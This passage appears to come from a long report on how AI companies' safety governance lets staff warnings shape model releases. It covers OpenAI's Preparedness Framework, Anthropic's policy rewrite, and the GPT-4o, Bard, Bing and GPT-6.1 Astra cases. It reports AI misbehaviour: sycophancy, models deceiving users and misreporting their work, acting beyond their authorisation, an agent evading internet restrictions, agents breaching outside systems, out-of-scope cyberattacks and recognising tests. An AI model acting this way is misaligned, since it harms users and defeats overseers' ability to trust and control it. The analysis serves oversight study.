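But the committee depends on company leadership to brief it on safety evaluations, and the decision procedure gives neither the advisory group nor other employees a right to take an objection directly to the committee. Members who can judge the test results themselves rely less on the briefing. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and to the committee. After release, the board can still order OpenAI to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it cannot recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download. Objections to releasing downloadable weights therefore need to reach the board beforehand.

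### How Astra went through the process

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded from expert assessments and the previous few days' internal test results that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached Critical, the framework's highest level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

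In the August announcement, OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. Applying the written rules this way can help testers, who then need only show that a danger remains possible, which is much easier than proving it. But OpenAI presents this as a precaution it has taken and does not promise to do it every time.

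Test results and expert judgement changed how OpenAI classified Astra, and the new classification brought stricter requirements under the framework. It is harder to tell who shaped the decision to release the model. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group would have made a recommendation and the chief executive or his delegate would have decided. OpenAI wrote publicly that "we now believe" Astra meets the threshold, and "we" could mean the group, the chief executive or both. OpenAI could have written the same sentence if the group had wanted to wait until October and the chief executive had overruled it.

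The framework therefore establishes only who had formal authority over Astra. Counting how often leadership overruled the group would help show who had authority in practice. Many of the records needed for this should exist, because OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the group receives, its decisions and its reasoning. The public gets test results and the company's reasons for the release, possibly with redactions.

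### What other employees can ask for

Employees outside the advisory group can ask OpenAI for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation, though the company can withhold highly sensitive details. The framework has no step at which staff comment on a planned release. It also sets no deadline for the summary, so an employee may receive it after the launch.

Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, or a concern about how the company carries it out, under OpenAI's separate Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to track and investigate these reports and to correct any breaches it confirms. It does not promise in the framework to tell the employee what it found or to hold a release in the meantime.

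OpenAI also lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may learn of a safety incident, along with automated monitoring, user complaints and calls from regulators or the press. Its incident plan then requires someone to assess how serious the matter is. An employee who sees a model misbehave during internal use may have more influence by reporting it this way than by objecting to a launch date.

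The table shows these arrangements at OpenAI. "No" means that neither framework provides the right, though another OpenAI policy might.

| Arrangement | Convener | Trigger | Duty to reply | Veto | Appeal | Published record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group review | Leadership, which appoints the members | A release that the framework covers | Leadership decides but need not answer the group | No | No, though the board can step in | Test results and reasons, with possible redactions |
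| Summary of results | The employee who asks | A request | The company provides a summary, within limits | No | No | No |
| Report of a breach | The employee who reports it | A suspected breach or poor implementation | The company investigates but need not tell the employee the result | No | No | No |
| Incident escalation | The employee who raises it | A possible safety incident | The company assesses it but need not tell the employee the result | No | No | A report to the authorities if the law requires one |
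| Board committee review | The committee | Its own choice | Leadership must supply the reports it asks for | Yes, through the board | No | No |

All of these arrangements except the incident plan cover a narrow range of dangers. The Preparedness Framework covers severe harm in three areas of ability, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The nine employees in the earlier example, whose model sometimes deletes users' files, would have a serious complaint, but it would normally fall far below this level. So would the complaint of the expert testers who thought that GPT-4o "felt" slightly off. In 2025 OpenAI also moved persuasion risks out of the Preparedness Framework and into its rules on model behaviour and use. Many problems that a feedback group is likely to notice therefore never reach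 the Safety Advisory Group.

Outside assessors, including Apollo Research, began work at OpenAI in November 2026. According to the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The frameworks give an employee who reaches the same finding no comparable right to have colleagues or the public read it.

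Anthropic's written rules let staff report possible breaches to a designated officer. A version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* from before the 2026 rewrite committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer and a process for staff to report to that officer anonymously. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy on reporting breaches and preventing retaliation, which it had released internally the month before. The update added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about possible breaches. The informal route could be quite useful, because an employee who sees only part of a project often cannot tell whether the company has broken a rule, and may not want to make an accusation to find out.

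Anthropic's reporting line, like OpenAI's line for concerns, is for breaches. An employee who thinks Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model while following its policy has no breach to report. A reporting line's usefulness to staff therefore depends on how much the policy requires of the company.

### The rewrite of Anthropic's pause commitment

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic defined levels of dangerous ability and the protections each required. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. This commitment had already become somewhat flexible before 2026. If a model needed the third level of protection and Anthropic could not provide it immediately, the company would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

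Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor attributed the change to a wish not to slow development.

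There is a reasonable argument for such a change. If one careful company pauses and its competitors carry on, less careful developers may release AI with the same dangerous abilities a few months later. The careful company would also lose revenue, and perhaps researchers, that it could have used for safety work. On this view, a pause makes sense only for a company far enough ahead to give up some of its lead.

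But a promise to pause is most useful when a competitor is close, since that is when executives most want to launch. In the earlier example of a competitor's coming release, a rule made in the spring would have held back the launch, but an exception for close competitors would have let it go ahead. The exception also weakens any pressure one company's pause might put on the others to stop. Which argument is stronger depends largely on whether competitors would respond to a pause, and nobody has tested that.

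The change affects what staff would have to prove. If an engineer at Anthropic showed that the safeguards on a new model did not work, that finding could have been enough to require a pause under the original commitment. The new one also requires somebody to establish that Anthropic has a significant lead over competitors, and executives are likely to know more about competitors than the engineer does. The rewrite therefore probably moved some authority from testers to executives.

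In a later update, version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Employees can urge such a pause, but they cannot report a refusal as a breach. Anthropic widened its reporting channels in the same month that it narrowed one of the most important duties staff could have reported it for breaking.

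Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

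Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model and a competitor's stop 60%. Under this rule, OpenAI could go down to 70% if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. A competitor with the same rule could not lower its own safeguards in response, because they would already be weaker than OpenAI's, so the two companies could not keep undercutting each other. But if a third developer had almost no safeguards, the other two would have almost no minimum to meet. The public announcement is probably the most useful condition for staff, because they would learn that the company had lowered its standard and could challenge its reasons.

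### Changing the rules at OpenAI

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on changes to the Preparedness Framework, as it does on releases, unless the board steps in. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which goes through the same decision process as its other recommendations. For the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI lists the advisory group, five senior officers and executive leadership as able to propose changes, but does not list other employees. The legal department oversees the process, and the board committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary see material changes "for oversight". OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of making them, which is too late for anyone outside the process to object beforehand.

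The rules have also lagged behind the models. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. The Free Press Journal reported that in August 2026, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached that level, the company was still rewriting the document, much of which dates to 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still working on a framework to make the practice official.

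The staged safety reviews that OpenAI described in November should at least let reviewers who see a model during research object before the company has announced a date or promised the model to customers. A written safety case could also help them by dividing the claim that a model is safe into smaller claims, so that someone who disagrees can point to the one that fails. It would be less useful to an employee who only feels that the model is unsafe, and it would mostly help people with the access and time to read it.

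Companies can also change what a rule means in practice by reorganising the people who carry it out. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of press reports. Three months earlier, OpenAI had named the Head of Preparedness among the officers who could propose changes to its newer framework. The framework's text would not show whether the reorganisation put safety reviewers closer to the teams that build the models or left them with less time and a manager who has other priorities.

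California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. No court has ruled on these claims, but the lawsuit could bring out evidence that the frameworks don't contain, such as what the Safety Advisory Group recommended before particular releases and how often leadership didn't follow its advice.

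## Releases that went ahead despite staff warnings

The best-documented case of a developer overruling its own testers is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, because the company published an account of how it weighed the testers' doubts and launched the update anyway. Three older cases, at Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, were reported mostly by current and former employees, and the companies have disputed parts of those reports.

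### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the year after it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The April 2025 update combined several changes, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores used in training. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI concluded in its early assessment that together they had weakened the main training signal that kept the model from flattering people. The updated model was sycophantic, agreeing with users and praising them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

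*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many versions of a ChatGPT update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. After these tests, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did a "vibe check" and objected to HH. A team member told the reporters that it had felt off.

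The two accounts differ on how specific the objection was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some thought the model "felt" slightly off. But three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The accounts could both be true if that discussion never became a formal test finding. In that case, some employees had identified the problem as sycophancy, but the people who approved the launch heard only that something seemed wrong.

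OpenAI gave two sets of good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model. It started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as OpenAI wanted. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The evaluation scores and A/B results were weaker evidence than they appeared. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, so good scores did not show whether the model was sycophantic. The A/B test relied on user ratings similar to those that had helped to train the model. If people tend to click thumbs-up on flattery, training on those clicks produces a flattering model, which will then do well in a test based on similar clicks. A good A/B result was therefore at least as likely for a sycophantic model as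 for a sound one. The expert testers were the one check that did not depend on what users enjoyed. Willison (2025), a software developer's commentary on OpenAI's account, takes it as more evidence that the AI industry runs on "vibes", but OpenAI launched this model despite the testers' subjective concerns.

OpenAI's decision still had some merit. The testers apparently could not say what was wrong, and a company that stopped for every feeling of unease would rarely release anything. OpenAI could also undo the update in about a day. However, it could have delayed the launch briefly without cancelling it, which would have let the testers work out what bothered them and let someone build a test for it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out, and OpenAI was already working on its own.

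The ease of a rollback also mattered more to the company than to its users. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to an OpenAI estimate cited in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). One user told the chatbot that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them. The rollback did not remove the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, which was among "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, described as too sycophantic.

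### OpenAI's promise to let testers' judgement block a launch

In its fuller account of the rollback, published on 2 May, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests looked good, so testers' opinions could be grounds for stopping a release. It also promised to approve model behaviour explicitly before each launch, to give spot checks more weight in the final decision, and sometimes to let volunteer users try a model early. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, had promised only changes such as giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

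If OpenAI keeps this promise, a vibe check becomes almost a blocking criterion. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, how strongly they must object, or who decides whether their objection is serious enough. An executive could consider a tester's unease, decide it is too slight to matter, and launch without breaking the promise.

Three months later, Georgetown Law could not establish whether OpenAI had carried out its corrective actions. The company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Georgetown Law also listed basic unanswered questions, including who had authorised the April update and what internal reports of sycophancy existed.

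OpenAI's later models behaved better. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. That October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. This is evidence that OpenAI worked on the fault, but new training methods and automated tests could have produced the same improvement without any tester blocking a launch.

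The pressure that worked against the testers in April returned in October 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to four employees, he wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A tester who objected that autumn that a new model was too flattering would again have been arguing against the company's goal of increasing usage.

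### Google's Bard in 2023

Shortly before Google launched Bard, its first public rival to ChatGPT, in March 2023, it asked employees to try the chatbot. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and another that its answers on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. These comments come from Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation that drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. In February, an employee had written in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that the chatbot's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

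Members of the team under Jen Gennai, Google's AI governance lead, concluded in a formal risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a "limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

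The difference between these accounts matters for judging who heard the warning. If Gennai is right, senior leaders received a longer list of risks than the reviewers had written. But her statement leaves open whether they also received the finding that the product was not ready, since a manager can make a review more thorough and still remove its recommendation.

Gennai's reply also suggests that the reviewers may have had some influence, since Google limited the launch and added safeguards. But according to employees, Google's leaders had already decided, around the time they declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022, that the public might forgive the shortcomings of products labelled "experiments". Google would therefore have used the label anyway, but the reviewers may have been responsible for some of the safeguards.

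Google had also relaxed its standards before the review. It scored products on several measures of readiness for release, and engineers still had to reach 100% on some, such as child safety. But in December Gennai told the responsible innovation group, which upheld Google's AI principles, that a product did not need to score 99% on fairness and might launch with 80 or 85%. After that meeting, reviewers could no longer block a launch over some biases that would previously have been enough to stop it.

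Some Google employees disagreed with the critics, thinking that the company had checked its new products sufficiently and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others wanted new technology to reach the public early so that feedback could improve it. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority. The investigation describes dangerous answers in tests but does not report that any of them injured a user after the launch. It is therefore stronger evidence that Google overruled its reviewers than that the reviewers were right to want a delay.

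### The compressed tests of GPT-4o in May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o despite staff complaints about how little time they had to test it. The model was the first big chance to apply the company's new procedure for testing catastrophic risks. Leaders had set a launch date in May, and some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it, according to three people quoted in a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal carried. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun, and the testers fitted the evaluations into one week. Fortune (2024), also citing unnamed sources, reports nine days.

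These employees expected GPT-4o to pass its tests and did not warn that it was dangerous, but many were dismayed that OpenAI treated the testing as an afterthought. Executives can easily set aside such a complaint in the week of a launch, because they can agree that the tests are rushed and still expect a good result. But if a company shortens its tests whenever it expects a model to pass, it will also shorten them for models that it wrongly expects to pass.

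OpenAI answered that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said the timing was "squeezed" but the week was enough. The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI also held back some of the model's multimedia features at first to continue its safety work. This limited the release, but OpenAI's statement does not establish whether staff complaints were the reason.

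The representative also described a fallback plan that he had agreed in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This made it much easier to act on a bad result, since the company could keep both its launch date and its party. The testers could therefore influence which model OpenAI launched, even if they could not move the date. However, the plan could only help with problems that a one-week test would find, and the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

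OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, and the representative recalled that the team had concluded, "Let's not do it again." But Georgetown Law notes that in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing. If that report is accurate, the 2024 complaints led the company to admit a problem but had little lasting effect on its schedule.

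### The GPT-4 test in India

In the earliest case, a review reportedly did not happen in time. In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor and partner, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. They defined capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product, and they used the process for GPT-4, according to Microsoft.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo was told that Microsoft had not first obtained the board's approval, the NZ Herald reported. His account is second-hand, and Microsoft denied the claim when it appeared in June 2024, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal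 reporter, supports Kokotajlo's main claim in a book. According to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Hagey writes that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval and that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors.

The same summary also alleges that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner, a director, later learned it had approved only one. If so, the directors could not have stepped in, because they believed the review had taken place.

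People in India encountered a strange Microsoft chatbot in autumn 2022. On 23 November, a user wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot, called Sydney, had told her she was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. Another user asked Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. Semafor found that the customer service representative answering questions on the forum seemed not to know what the users were talking about. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI also warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot based on OpenAI's unreleased model to Bing. Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023, and in long conversations the chatbot threatened users and told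 a newspaper columnist that it loved him.

Users in India could see the test model's faults months before the wider launch. The forum posts suggest that complaints can fail to reach anyone who could act on them, though they do not prove that the Indian test used GPT-4.

### Outweighed or bypassed

| Case | Channel | Form of the warning | Who decided | Evidence or reasons on the other side | Outcome |
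|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Joint safety board | None from the board, if it had no chance to review the test | Microsoft, reportedly | None that the board could weigh | Users reported hostile replies |
| Bard, 2023 | Staff testing, an internal message group and a risk review | Dangerous answers and a finding that Bard was not ready | Gennai or a group of senior leaders | Competition from ChatGPT and the planned safeguards | Launch as an "experiment" |
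| GPT-4o, 2024 | Complaints from staff | Too little time for tests | OpenAI's leaders | The preparedness team's view that a week was enough, and the fallback plan | Launch in May |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Vibe check by experts | The model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI, which has named nobody | Good evaluations and A/B tests | Launch, then a rollback within days |

In April 2025, the decision-makers heard the warning but decided other considerations mattered more. The same probably happened with the complaints about the 2024 schedule, since the preparedness team discussed the tight timing with leaders beforehand. If Kokotajlo and Hagey are right, Microsoft bypassed the board for the release in India. Bard is an intermediate case, because the leaders who approved it may have read the risks the reviewers listed but not their conclusion.

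Better evidence can help employees when management hears their warnings but gives other considerations more weight. If the Model Behavior team had brought a page of examples and a sycophancy score, OpenAI would have had to weigh one measurement against another. Such evidence doesn't help a panel that nobody consults. That panel needs a practical barrier, such as a rule that engineers cannot give a product access to a new model until the panel signs off. The joint board seems to have had the strongest formal position of any channel in the table, but it may have had the least effect on what happened.

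### Why overruled warnings look so accurate

Whether the public hears of a staff warning depends partly on how the warning turns out, so these cases are poor evidence that staff are usually right or that management usually ignores them.

| | The warning was right | The warning was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Management overruled it** | The product fails in public and journalists ask who knew | The launch goes well and nobody has reason to mention the warning |
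| **Management followed it** | The company fixes the fault and the launch looks ordinary | The company loses some time, which few outsiders notice |

The effect can be very large. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, testers flagged 115, of which 20 had a serious flaw. Suppose executives overruled every flag, and journalists reported 80% of the warnings that proved correct and 2% of those that did not. They would report on 16 flawed models and about 2 sound ones. About 89% of the warnings that newspaper readers saw would be correct, compared with 17% of all the warnings.

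Warnings that management took seriously tend to get less attention. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika, an app for creating AI companions, use the technology. Others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe this as background to the harms of 2025, and it might have attracted little interest if those harms hadn't occurred.

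Warnings can also become news without a public failure, when employees are unhappy enough to talk to reporters, as happened with the complaints about Bard and the 2024 tests. Staff who thought the decision reasonable have less reason to talk. Bloomberg found some at Google, but nobody can tell from such interviews how many employees held each view.

OpenAI's own account also relies on hindsight. The company wrote that, looking back, the testers had been "hinting at something important", but it examined their comments because the launch had gone wrong. How much attention their unease deserved beforehand depends on how often they had felt the same about other updates. Their opinion of the March version would be especially useful, since Altman later called that too sycophantic as well. OpenAI could settle the question by recording each tester's verdict before every launch and publishing how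 the verdicts compared with the results.

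## Releases delayed, limited or cancelled after internal findings

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release within days or weeks, because the model had done badly in the company's own safety tests. Six months earlier OpenAI had shelved an adult mode for ChatGPT after employees, advisers and investors objected. In April Anthropic had decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. In all three cases people inside the company had first raised or found a problem, but it is harder to establish that the company would otherwise have gone ahead.

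### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI meant the model to follow GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. It could do more difficult tasks from start to finish without human help, and it wrote better, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal story that Mint republished. It also showed less of what OpenAI calls "model laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult.

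Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and worse at staying within its authorisation. It did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. A model trained to persist through obstacles may also push past limits that the user wanted it to respect. Jain gave no scores for either fault in the published interview.

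OpenAI cancelled only the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it kept the base model for later versions of GPT-6 and planned to look for the cause of the faults and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models the week before, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, but it told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was a different case.

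NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called the decision a delay, which was a fair description. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### Test results, reviewers and other staff

OpenAI already had formal tests for both kinds of fault. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. In one test, which OpenAI described two days before GPT-6 Astra's launch, the company gave models the hardest tasks from a cybersecurity evaluation and checked whether they would try to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

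OpenAI probably ran the same tests on GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have let its reviewers compare the new scores with the old ones. The experts who had doubts about the GPT-4o update in April 2025 had no sycophancy test to point to. This probably explains part of the difference between the two outcomes.

However, the test results do not seem to have settled the matter automatically. Jain spoke of a bar that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite" meet and of finding the right line between two aims, and neither remark suggests a fixed pass mark. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI did introduce what it called a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", but this applies to whether employees can use a model, an earlier decision than whether to release it.

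The release of GPT-6.2 Astra is further evidence that OpenAI's release decisions involve judgement. The model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, according to a company summary quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after cancelling another model partly for misreporting its work. The fault may have been much smaller in GPT-6.2 Astra, but a rule against any decline in honesty would have stopped both models, so somebody must have judged how much decline was acceptable.

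That judgement may become more important as tests become less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when OpenAI was testing it, and thezvi points out that similar scores may then hide worse behaviour. A model is less likely to take employees' ordinary work for a test, which is a reason to give their observations more weight than OpenAI gave its testers' unease in 2025.

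The press accounts credit researchers, with Mint referring to concerns they raised during internal testing and NPR to concerns "voiced by its researchers". The researchers were most likely assigned reviewers, since finding such faults was part of their work. The accounts do not specify whether they recommended cancelling the launch or only reported the results and left the decision to executives. None of the accounts describes objections from employees outside the testing work. It seems most likely that formal tests revealed the problem and that reviewers and managers judged it serious enough to stop the launch.

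Even this reading relies heavily on Jain. Most of the coverage repeats Jain's interview or statement, so agreement between newspapers adds little evidence. Jain is also a manager who speaks for the company, and could sincerely give the test results as the reason without mentioning a disagreement over them.

### Whether OpenAI would have cancelled it anyway

OpenAI had many other reasons to be careful that week. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and in the days before the cancellation the company disclosed that its models had also accessed the websites of two US government agencies. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. AI executives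 were due at the White House the next day. President Trump, however, had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails, as CBS News noted.

These pressures could have made the test results more influential or made them irrelevant. Outside pressure increases the harm a flawed launch would do to the company, and in the earlier example of testers who flag models, a flag affected the release decision only when that harm was within a certain range.

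| Cost of a flawed launch | Testers raise no flag | Testers raise a flag | Does the flag change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times the gain | Launch | Launch | No |
| 9 times the gain | Launch | Stop | Yes |
| 30 times the gain | Stop | Stop | No |

If the Hugging Face breach moved OpenAI from the first row to the second, the cancellation required both the breach and the testers' finding, and the testers had influence in the full sense. If the breach and everything after it moved OpenAI to the third row, the company would have held back even a model with excellent results.

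OpenAI's other launches are evidence against the third row. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week before the cancellation, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. By then the breach was public and the Florida lawsuit was three months old, so OpenAI could evidently still launch a model with acceptable results. The comparison is imperfect because Sol and Luna were less powerful and the pressure grew in the last few days before the cancellation. Even so, it is fairly likely that OpenAI would not have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without the findings about it.

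The breach probably also raised OpenAI's standard, since the company reports that it strengthened its alignment training and thresholds afterwards. OpenAI might therefore have gone ahead with a launch in May despite a finding that was enough to stop one in September.

At least one model was released despite going beyond the limits of its tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reported that the model carried out a full attack on targets outside the task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks much less often when the researchers told it that anything not listed was out of scope. OpenAI's own tests had found it better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its limits. The results that reviewers bring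 to executives, and the earlier model used for comparison, can therefore matter a great deal.

OpenAI also lost unusually little by waiting. Customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old, and OpenAI could put most of its work on the cancelled version into the next one. The timing was still awkward, because Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the cancellation, and OpenAI's developer conference, where it had often launched products, was the next day. But OpenAI lost perhaps a month or two of sales of an improved model, which is closer to the loss from the two-week delay in the earlier example than to the loss from giving up a launch altogether.

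OpenAI's plans to sell shares are another possible but weak explanation. Bloomberg reported that by November the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its stock market listing until the following year. A company in that position may worry that an accident would frighten investors, but it may worry just as much about telling them that its newest model has failed.

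### The July breach and the delay to GPT-6 Astra

Outside events more clearly affected the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks because of the Hugging Face breach, Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Astra had no part in the breach, but the pause covered some of its training. Staff did not have to persuade anyone to pause development, although employees had warned about security for years.

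Internal tests led to a second delay. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). At launch, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. The test results are a good explanation for this limit, because it covers the ability the tests measured. If OpenAI had been responding only to the breach, tighter controls on its own agents would have been a more natural response.

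The reviewers' findings therefore probably influenced the terms of the release. There is less reason to think the findings could have prevented it, because OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Restrictions on access can also come entirely from outside the company, as they did for the preview of GPT-5.6.

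### Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In the model's system card, the company attributed this decision to the large increase in the model's abilities and said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction.

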